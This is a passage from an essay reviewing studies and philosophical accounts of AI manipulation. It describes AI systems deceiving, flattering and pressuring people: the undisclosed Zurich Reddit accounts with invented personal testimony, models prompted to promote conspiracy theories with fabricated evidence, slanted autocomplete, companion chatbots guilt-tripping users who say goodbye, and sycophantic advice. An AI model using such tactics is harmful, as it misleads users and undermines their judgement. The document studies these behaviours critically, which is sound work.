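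The difference between text and images makes sense. A realistic picture of a flood is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so the influence of a generated picture depends on a mistake about its source. The quality of an argument about drug imports doesn't depend on who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result. They had asked GPT-4o for evidence and expert endorsements, and they expect a label to matter more for messages that sound personal and human.

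Knowing that a model may have been instructed to persuade has a larger effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a model instructed to change their political views. Before the conversation, some of them read a short warning that LLMs are not always accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in participants' attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), but did not detectably reduce their trust in generative AI in general. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

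In points, the reduction is only about 2 on the 100-point scale. Attitudes in the control groups moved by 8.4 points on average, so this looks more like a quarter than a half. The two figures probably differ because the baseline change varied a great deal between topics, and Orchinik and Rand converted each reduction into a percentage before averaging. The percentage may also understate the effect on persuasion itself. The model nearly always argued against the participant's initial view, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway, so some of the baseline change was not persuasion and no warning could have removed it. On the other hand, some participants may have taken the warning as a hint not to report changing their minds.

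In the second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which side the model had instructions to argue for. This made no significant further difference, although with about 400 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate one. Participants may not have needed the information, since the model's side would have been clear after its first reply or two. Having in mind that a chatbot can have an aim at all seems to be what helped. This supports the reply about kinds of awareness, because an attentive user could have worked out most of what the warning contained.

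None of these experiments tested how people respond when they fully know the method. The warning mentioned selective information only in general terms. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a system choose the most promising of a dozen or more candidate replies, participants could not see the ones it rejected. It would be useful to know whether people told about this procedure would still find the replies as persuasive. Susser and colleagues argue that a notice alone does not neutralise manipulation, because people also need to know who is influencing them, why, and by what strategy.

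### Slanted suggestions and slanted answers

Persuasion is fairly easy to recognise in a conversation, but much harder to recognise in a writing assistant's suggestions for continuing a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one answer. These participants' texts, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, leaned towards that answer.

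Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same pattern on other social issues in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than the same arguments did as plain text, so the arguments' content doesn't fully explain the effect.

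Warning people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, in contrast to what Orchinik and Rand found. One possible explanation is that people arguing with a chatbot can discount its claims as coming from the other side, whereas people who have accepted a suggestion see the argument as partly their own. The influence does not depend on people being unaware of it, so it does not meet Strudler's condition. But people who received no warning were unaware of it and apparently would not easily have found out, so on Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence account, an operator who chose the slant to change their minds would be manipulating them.

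Personalisation could slant a commercial chatbot's answers without users noticing. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy audited the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on a user's earlier conversations. The researchers used each participant's account to ask the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). The models were not told which answers had used memory.

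With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party. They were at least a point closer to that party than the answers without memory 19% of the time, and at least a point further away 14% of the time. The slant was subtle. Raters found only two outright recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the sources and tone did not lean further towards either party. The difference seems to be in emphasis. For example, answers to Democratic users named the Republican candidate first 48% of the time with memory on, down from 56% without it. Princeton CITP describe these results as preliminary, and the shift among Republicans was not statistically clear on its own.

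A user would find this slant almost impossible to detect. Each user normally sees only one version of an answer, and switching memory off and asking again would not help much, because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. On local election news, 24% of pairs of answers with the same memory setting differed by at least a point, compared with 38% of pairs with different settings. So the slant is covert in Susser and colleagues' sense. But the audit measured answers, not beliefs, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the slant. It may simply be a side effect of making answers relevant to each user. The slant is also small and towards views that users already hold, so it might not change anyone's mind.

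### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

A clearer case of hidden influence occurred on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running AI accounts there for months without telling the members. The accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts claimed to be people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model had first used the recipient's earlier posts to guess their age, gender and politics.

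Members of the forum award a mark to comments that change their view. The researchers reported, in a draft they later decided not to publish, that the AI comments earned this mark three to six times as often as human ones. This is weak evidence of how persuasive the comments were, because the forum's usual commenters may differ from the AI accounts in how and when they reply, and nobody randomly assigned readers to AI or human comments.

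The members came to the forum to have their views challenged, so the attempt to persuade them was open. They didn't know that the commenters were AI systems, that the comments were part of an experiment, or that some comments drew on a profile of the reader. The results of Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the ordinary arguments in these comments might have persuaded readers about as well if they had been labeled as AI-written. The invented testimony could hardly have done so, because a rape victim's report of her experience is evidence only if she exists.

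### Which belief shifts count

Susser and colleagues' account implies that the large shifts in the survey experiments are generally not manipulation, because participants could easily see that the model was arguing for one side. The same holds for the 13-point shifts produced by the AI that beat the champion debaters, if its readers could tell that it was trying to persuade them. The warning experiments make this conclusion less secure, because part of such a shift evidently depends on people not having the chatbot's aim in mind. Some of that part might count as manipulation if people have to be aware of the aim while they are being persuaded, but none of it does if it is enough that they could easily have become aware.

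This view of manipulation does cover the Zurich accounts, and it would cover a writing assistant whose operator had deliberately slanted its suggestions. It would also cover Kalla's stealth chatbot to the extent that it changed anyone's views, but it hardly changed any, so this was mostly an attempt at manipulation. The Princeton slant is hidden but apparently unintended, and nobody has shown that it shifts beliefs.

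The same text from an ordinary chatbot could be manipulative or not. If the chatbot's operator secretly instructed it to favour a policy, its influence would be manipulation even if all its arguments were accurate. But an openly partisan chatbot that accidentally gets some of its dozens of claims wrong does not manipulate its users on this account, however many false beliefs they form.

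## Influence through false or bad reasons

Many people will think the hidden-influence account misidentifies what is wrong with manipulation, because they mind ending up with bad reasons, whether or not they can see who supplied them. Philosophers have developed this objection into trickery accounts, which focus on the faulty beliefs and feelings a manipulator tries to produce, and reason-tracking accounts, which focus on whether the influence follows the reasons its target actually has.

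### Faulty beliefs, emotions and attention

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a person acts manipulatively by trying to make someone else's fall short of those standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that matters little to the decision. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, is a common example. He convinces Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him, which leaves Othello with a false belief, unjustified jealousy and a preoccupation with a lost handkerchief.

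Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good" while knowing that they are bad. Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition adds that the faults manipulation produces in the target are typically against the target's interests, or probably so in the circumstances. A man who exaggerates the risks of smoking to get his brother to quit is a manipulator under Noggle's definition but might not be under Barnhill's.

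Trickery accounts help explain which emotional appeals are acceptable, a question left open by the idea that manipulation gets around someone's reason. Fear of lung cancer suits the danger of smoking, so a graphic picture that produces it need not be manipulative. A guilt trip is manipulative if the guilt is out of proportion, even when the target can see what is happening. Nagging and peer pressure fit these accounts less well because they need not involve a false belief or an unfitting emotion. Noggle has since proposed a broader account, based on mistakes, that is meant to include them.

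Michael Klenk objects in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that definitions like these mistake a side effect of manipulation for its aim. A salesman who plays on a customer's fear of burglars wants to sell an alarm, and he may not care whether her fear is excessive.

### Influence that does not follow reasons

Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. In Massimo Renzo's more detailed version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. For example, if a doctor invents a local epidemic to get a patient vaccinated, the patient does something he has good reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

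Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Roughly, persuasion tracks reasons if it depends on whether the reasons are good, so the persuader would drop an argument if they learned it was unsound.

All three need to specify which reasons they mean. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) shows why with a case in which a ninety-year-old woman with about six months to live demands an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening. Her doctor thinks the treatment should go to someone who will live to benefit from it. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down.

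The patient believes that no treatment that might improve her health is futile, so by her own values she had reason to insist on treatment, and the doctor led her to a worse decision. But if fairness to other patients counts, she may have had a moral reason to refuse treatment, and the doctor got her to act as that reason required. Renzo could call this manipulation either way, since she didn't refuse for the sake of other patients. Someone who looks only at whether the target makes the right choice must first decide whose interests count.

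### Bad in fact or bad in the influencer's eyes

Suppose a woman sincerely believes that a vaccine causes infertility and shows her sister a false statistic. Mills and Noggle define manipulation by what the influencer thinks of the reasons, so on their definitions she doesn't manipulate her sister. Hanna and Cass Sunstein define it by whether the reasons or mental states are actually faulty, which brings her much closer to manipulation. That seems harsh for an honest mistake.

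Relying on the influencer's opinion can also give odd results. A salesman who thinks an extended warranty is worthless might talk a customer into buying one that turns out to be a bargain. He tried to trick her, but she bought it for good reasons. Saying that he acted manipulatively sounds more natural than saying that he manipulated her. Barnhill suggests that we use the word inconsistently on this point.

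The disagreement matters for LLMs because many of their errors are more like the woman's mistake than the salesman's trick. If a reason only has to be bad in fact, any chatbot that persuades people with a wrong figure may be manipulating them. If the influencer has to think the reason is bad, someone must have an opinion about it. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement, so it is unclear whose opinion of its arguments should count. The people who build a chatbot and write its instructions usually never see the argument it makes.

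The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for honest persuasion, which Noggle also discusses. One is that persuaders should offer the reasons that convinced them. A politician violates it if he warns voters about crime by immigrants when his real fear is that immigrants will become citizens and vote for his opponents. Lin's election experiments violate it too, because nobody involved could have been convinced by both the arguments for Harris and those for Trump. But barristers also routinely violate this condition in their work. Dowding claims only that persuasion meeting all his conditions is not manipulative, and leaves open how much other persuasion is.

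### The same method for truth and falsehood

LLMs change people's minds mainly by giving them facts and arguments, as rational persuasion is supposed to do. If this works because the reasons are good, it should work better for true conclusions than for false ones. Research on conspiracy theories provides a test, because most of these theories are false.

This research began with a 2024 paper in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who found that a short conversation with an LLM substantially and durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, report that the three researchers attributed the effect partly to the model's familiarity with obscure versions of each theory and with counterarguments that most people wouldn't know. When researchers later varied the instructions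 and the framing of the conversation, they found that the effect depended mainly on relevant facts and evidence.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method when there were few facts to give. The experiments took place in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, a conversation with an LLM lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else, and by about 6 points compared with a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, which is a good reason for doubt, so the model used less evidence and more often advised caution until more came out.

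Some of its other replies had less to do with whether the theories were true. One told a participant that unfounded theories disrespect the victims and their families. That may be a reason not to spread a theory, but it is not evidence that the theory is false. Even a chatbot that leads people towards the truth can give them a bad reason to believe it.

In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans each name a theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. A fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The researchers explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence, except in the third experiment, when they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

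| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

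These are changes from each participant's earlier rating, because the experiments had no control group. However, earlier studies of this kind found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic.

GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. Large changes were somewhat more common when it argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

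The researchers also told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, but it argued against them in 62.5% of those conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can evidently build a model that resists this use.

### How good the reasons seemed

In the first experiment, participants who heard the AI argue for the conspiracy theory rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 among those who heard it argue against the theory. They also reported learning more new information (6.15 vs. 5.14 out of 10) and found the AI more collaborative. They considered it no more biased, although 26.5% of its claims were false, compared with 11.8% when it argued against the theory.

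Their trust in AI also rose slightly more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. This gap was only marginal when the researchers repeated the experiment with standard GPT-4o. In one pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the AI that argued against the theories received the higher overall ratings. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and its discussion repeats the original finding.

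Some of the difference arose because participants had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI that argued for the theory was agreeing with them and could easily seem more cooperative. Invented evidence is also bound to be new to people. Still, if people could reliably sense when they were getting bad reasons, the AI promoting the conspiracy theories should have received clearly worse ratings. A user's impression that a chatbot gave him good reasons is therefore poor evidence that it did, and so are surveys in which people say that a chatbot informed them rather than manipulated them.

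After the first experiment, the researchers told these participants that the AI might have used false information, and another AI rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. This suggests that people had been responding to what looked like evidence and could give up the conclusion once they learned that the evidence was bad. But the correction came immediately and addressed the very claims they had just heard, and few people misled by a chatbot outside a study would get one like it.

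People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the final experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The case against the theory reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. The case for it increased that proportion by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and had no detectable effect with Gemini. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when sharing something that might be false. If so, many participants doubted their new belief enough that they would not risk their reputation by sharing it.

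### Some of the facts are false

The simplest reply to the puzzle is that a false fact is not a good reason, even if it would be reasonable to act on it if it were true. One participant was undecided about whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, with a confidence of 49 out of 100. GPT-4o supported the idea with made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99. It fell to 10 after the correction explained that the trails are ordinary condensation. On any version of the trickery account, this was manipulation, assuming that the researchers' permission to invent evidence counts as knowing that the reasons would be bad.

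Falsehoods seem to have contributed more to persuasion here than in the *Levers* experiments on political issues, where Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to make the case for the theory and often argued against it. Where it did make the case, it kept 64% of its usual effect, or roughly 7.6 points. Giving up invented evidence thus reduced the model's persuasive effect by about a third. The difference from *Levers* may arise because there are plenty of true things to say on either side of most policy questions, but far fewer in support of a false theory.

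This reply does not apply to most of the documented influence. In the *Levers* experiments, accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, but the great majority of the models' claims were still accurate.

### True facts chosen to fit a conclusion

An accurate argument can still be misleading. Governments have seeded clouds with chemicals, and aircraft can leave trails that last for hours. Someone who hears these two facts but isn't told that the trails are condensation may reasonably start to wonder about chemtrails. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and Costello and colleagues think GPT-4o did this when they told it to be accurate. Across the first three experiments, even the most accurate quarter of conversations arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief by 5 to 12 points.

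The trickery account can explain what is wrong with paltering. Each fact the persuader states is true, but together the facts are a bad reason for the conclusion and draw attention away from what matters most. The wrong is harder to explain when the persuader believes the conclusion and may well be right.

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) gives the example of Anna, who is strongly pro-choice and is arguing with Bob about abortion. She deliberately doesn't mention some facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would mistakenly take them as a reason for caution. Anna believes she is giving Bob good reasons for a true belief and keeping him from an error, so on Mills's definition she doesn't manipulate him.

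Breakey thinks Anna does manipulate Bob, and calls this rational manipulation. It occurs when someone who sincerely believes a conclusion withholds true information for fear that it would lead the listener astray, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect this. Bob thinks he is weighing the considerations for himself, but Anna has chosen which ones he can weigh. She couldn't tell him what she was doing without making her case less convincing. This fits Orchinik and Rand's finding that a warning that mentioned selective information made people harder to persuade.

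Breakey's definition allows a lot of one-sidedness. Salesmen and politicians don't have to make the other side's case, because everyone knows what their job is. Leading with the strongest points when time is short isn't manipulation either, although that excuse doesn't apply in a long discussion. It would be a weak excuse for an LLM, which writes so fast that it could easily include the main opposing point.

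By this standard, a chatbot that plainly argues for one side, as in most of the survey experiments, is in the salesman's position. A chatbot that an energy company secretly set up to promote nuclear power is in Anna's position at best, since its users have good reason to expect a balanced answer. But openly partisan chatbots may be a less clear case than salesmen. Breakey warns that persuaders can think their role is obvious when it isn't, and many people know chatbots mainly as a source of neutral help with other things.

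Jones and Bergen doubt that there is always a clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, citing the selective use of facts as an example. Every argument leaves some facts out, and in Breakey's view, whether an omission is manipulative depends on the reason for it. A reader can't tell from the text alone what that reason was.

### More claims than anyone can check

The models in the conspiracy experiments made about 35 claims per conversation, of which about 12 were specific, checkable and relevant to the theory. The typical conversation in the experiments with GPT-4o lasted five to six minutes. If checking a claim took two minutes, checking those 12 would take 24 minutes, at least four times as long as the conversation, so people have to take most of what they read on trust.

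Noggle reports that the political theorist Andrew Sabl has described something similar among politicians. A team releases a huge amount of information about complicated procedures and then offers its own slanted interpretation to make sense of it. No individual item has to be false, because most people are too bewildered to see what the team is doing.

Relying on trust can be reasonable. Hardly anyone checks an encyclopedia, but people have good reason to believe what it says because encyclopedias are mostly right. If a chatbot is just as reliable, then 12 claims from it are fairly good reasons even if nobody checks them. But participants in the conspiracy experiments had no assurance that the AI was reliable, and those who trusted AI more at the outset were easier to persuade, whether it was leading them towards the truth or away from it.

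A long list of arguments can also mislead people without containing any false claims, if they take its length as a sign that the case is strong. That made some sense when arguments took effort to find, because there were usually fewer for false conclusions. But an LLM can produce a long list for almost any conclusion, so length is now a bad reason to believe one. On the trickery account, an operator who asks for more claims in order to exploit this habit would be manipulating readers. The experiments don't show how much of the effect of volume comes from people judging by length.

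### Sound arguments for the wrong motive

Gorin's most difficult case involves no false claims. Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, looks for the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and takes his own life.

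Jacques reasons well from what he believes, and James exploits no bias or weakness in his thinking. Yet Gorin thinks that James manipulates him. One could object that James does something far worse than manipulation, and that the horror of the case affects our judgement. Even so, the case shows that a listener can respond to good reasons from a persuader who doesn't care whether they are good, although persuaders in such cases usually do care. James would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had been more likely to work.

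The system that Hackenburg and colleagues built to send whichever candidate reply had the highest predicted effect is like James in this respect, though without the malice. It would have sent a weak argument over a strong one if the weak one had scored higher. An operator who deliberately used such a system would be failing to track reasons in Gorin's sense, even if every reply were accurate and the user weighed each one sensibly.

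This may seem too strict, since all persuaders consider what will work. A charity worker picks the story she expects to move people most. But she would presumably stop telling it if she found out it was untrue, and the selection system had no such check. An operator could add one by having the system discard inaccurate or misleading replies before choosing the most effective of the rest. Its persuasion would then depend at least partly on whether the reasons were good.

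### Accurate, inaccurate and one-sided persuasion

The accounts differ on all but the easiest cases. In the table, the "operator" is whoever sets up the chatbot to persuade.

| What users receive | Trickery, if the reasons must be bad in fact | Trickery, if the operator must think them bad | Gorin's reason-tracking account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and balanced arguments, which the operator would withdraw if they proved unsound | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
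| Accurate and balanced arguments, sent only because they work | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| False claims that nobody intended | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Probably not, as the failure isn't deliberate |
| False claims that the operator asked for | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| True facts selected to support a false conclusion | Manipulation | Manipulation if the operator knows the conclusion is false | Manipulation if the operator doesn't care whether it is true |

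Most of the political persuasion in the survey experiments falls between these rows. The models gave largely accurate arguments for one side of questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether to build nuclear power stations. These arguments did not support a false conclusion, which would have made them bad reasons, and participants could see that they were hearing one side. On either trickery account, then, most of the change in beliefs was not manipulation, though the part that depended on false claims may have been. The persuasion looks more like manipulation on Gorin's account, because the researchers assigned the models a side and told them to win people over to it, and most of the instructions would have been the same if the other side had had the better arguments.

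## Influence through pressure, flattery and attachment

When Irving lets Tonya know that he will sulk if she refuses, he hides nothing and doesn't have to say anything false. She may be right to give in, if she values the friendship more than her own plan. Accounts that define manipulation by hiddenness or bad reasons have trouble explaining cases like this, and some philosophers treat pressure as a separate form of manipulation.

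### Costs that fall short of a threat

An early version of this view appears in a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. In their example, a physician makes clear to a patient that she will be upset if he doesn't take a drug he needs. He isn't convinced the drug is the best course, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused without overwhelming difficulty, so this isn't coercion, but she hasn't persuaded him either. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such in-between cases manipulation.

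Joel Feinberg similarly ranked ways of getting people to act by how forceful they are, from compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation between coercion and persuasion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver added a condition about the influencer's purpose. In their view, influence becomes manipulative when its main aim shifts from convincing someone in good faith that an action makes sense by their own standards to getting their agreement by deliberately exploiting weak points in their motivation.

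Some condition like this is necessary because what honest people say can also make it unpleasant to refuse them. A woman who tells her brother that she will be sad if he misses her wedding gives him a true and relevant reason to come. If she brings it up for the fifth time because she knows he can't bear the subject, she is using pressure. Most of these philosophers regard pressure as one form of manipulation among others.

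The survey experiments involved very little pressure, since participants could leave early and a chatbot run by strangers has few ways to penalize people for refusing. It can hint that decent people disagree with the user, but a user who doesn't care about its approval can ignore the hint. The petition experiments came closer to pressure, because one of the strategies that worked there, getting people to agree to small steps first, may rely partly on their dislike of seeming inconsistent.

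### A weakness or a mistake

Joel Rudinow first defined manipulation, in 1978, as trying to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, so his final definition mentions only deception and playing on a weakness. (Deception alone isn't enough for him, as his view of the man at the fork in the road shows.)

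A salesman who refuses to leave people's doorsteps is a nuisance if he does it to everyone. On Rudinow's definition, the same pressure is manipulation if he chooses a widow who hasn't had a visitor for weeks because he expects her to buy something rather than be rude.

Defining manipulation as deception or playing on a weakness doesn't explain what the two have in common. According to Robert Noggle's Mistake Account, published in 2025, both work by inducing a mistake. Someone who is tricked adopts a false belief or an unfitting emotion, while someone who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement, a mistake philosophers call akrasia. For example, a father shows akrasia if he has decided that the family can't afford a new phone but buys one at the tenth request while still thinking he shouldn't. Michael Cholbi has made a related suggestion, that manipulation can wear down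 people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether pressure works through akrasia, and refers to a 2025 book by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Faden, Beauchamp and King's example of the patient is one reason to doubt that it does. If refusing the drug will upset his doctor, taking it may well be his best option, and he may think so. He then makes no mistake in taking it, yet the doctor still seems to have manipulated him. Noggle could reply that the patient exaggerates how much her displeasure matters, but some patients will judge this correctly.

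The account has a practical advantage for research on LLMs because it suggests looking for people who do what they had decided against.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. A GPT model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a randomly chosen farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

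These conversations show what the apps send, but not whether people stay longer as a result, because a model played the users. They are still the clearest examples so far of LLMs applying pressure, and most of the accounts of manipulation apply to them. A user who believes that the chatbot will be lonely has probably acquired a false belief. A user who doesn't believe this may still feel guilty, as Anne Barnhill observed of guilt trips between people. If he had decided to go to bed but stays up another hour against his own judgement, he makes Noggle's second kind of mistake. If the company designed the replies to exploit loneliness, it is playing on a weakness in Rudinow's sense.

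The hidden-influence account fits less well, since the user can hardly miss the plea. But he may not realise that the company benefits from keeping him talking.

A user can easily ignore a chatbot's plea to stay unless he cares about the chatbot or feels he owes it some politeness. The same plea from a customer service chatbot would just seem strange. Anything that makes people attached to a chatbot, such as its agreeing with them, therefore also gives its operator more ways to pressure them.

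### Experiments on agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how common it is when people ask for personal advice. Across 11 models, AI replies affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than human replies did.

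Some of the study's more striking figures are less informative than they look. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. But the models were asked to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have produced about the same rate. When the models explicitly took a side on a set of harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. But a typical model took a side in only slightly more than a fifth of its replies, so about one reply in ten was an outright endorsement.

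The same paper reports three experiments on how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit readers had judged them at fault, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

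| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right (approving minus disapproving) | Willingness to repair (approving minus disapproving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large differences for one short exchange, and neither the tone nor the label detectably changed them. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others. Participants still preferred the approving model. In the live chats, they rated its replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

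The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from flattery. For the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. They didn't include a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap of 1.04 points may therefore come largely from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves.

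No one knew who had been right in the participants' own quarrels, either. The disapproving model would have condemned the participants and the approving model would have excused them, whoever was at fault. On Gorin's reason-tracking account, the two models are equally good candidates for manipulation and differ only in how much people liked them.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four LLMs. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic than the average person. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reported that participants enjoyed these conversations because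 of the validation, and that the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

A single conversation may be a poor guide to the effects of months of use. For their working paper *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five experiments on 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI immediately provides emotional support and changes how users approach their closest relationships. Kalla's stealth chatbot had almost no effect over eight weeks, but it was arguing against what its users already thought. People resist flattery less, and the working paper's title suggests that its longer-term effects may be less on their opinions than on how they get on with other people.

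### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a chatbot's agreement can mislead even someone who weighs evidence perfectly, if they are wrong about how the chatbot chooses what to tell them. These effects therefore need not come from vanity, even though people like agreement.

Suppose a woman is trying to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. She considers two rules equally likely, "even numbers going up by two" and "any three even numbers". She tells a chatbot that she suspects the first, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example. Imagine 10 sequences fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would be a hundred times more likely under the narrow rule (1/10) than under the broad one (1/1,000), so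 her confidence in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to 99%.

But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 to match her guess, it would have offered the same example whichever rule was true. The example is then no evidence about the rule, and her confidence should stay at 50%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumed that the example depended on the rule.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. If people propose hypotheses in proportion to how likely they find them, and the chatbot returns examples that fit, the average belief in each hypothesis across all users doesn't change. But as the conversation continues, each user becomes more certain of whatever they happened to propose, without becoming any more accurate.

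They tested this with 557 people, who had three rounds with GPT-5.1 to discover the rule "three even numbers". Of those who received random even sequences, 29.5% found the rule. Only 8.4% did when the model was told to choose examples that matched their guess, and 5.9% when it wasn't told which examples to choose. This default version also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one did.

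People and models tend to come up with examples like 8-10-12 anyway, so the default model may not have been trying to please anyone. Of the participants who used a version told to praise them enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the default. Giving people examples that fit their guess seems to have mattered more than complimenting them on it. A polite, restrained chatbot could therefore mislead its users in the same way, and they would have less reason to suspect it.

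### When no opinion changes

A man who opposes nuclear power both before and after talking to a sycophantic chatbot may still have been manipulated, even though manipulation seems to require a change in its target. There are two reasons for thinking so.

The user may have become more confident in his opinion. If he moves from mild doubt to certainty, he will be less likely to listen to the next person who disagrees. If that certainty rests on examples chosen to suit him, he has the kind of faulty mental state that the trickery account describes, even if his opinion is correct.

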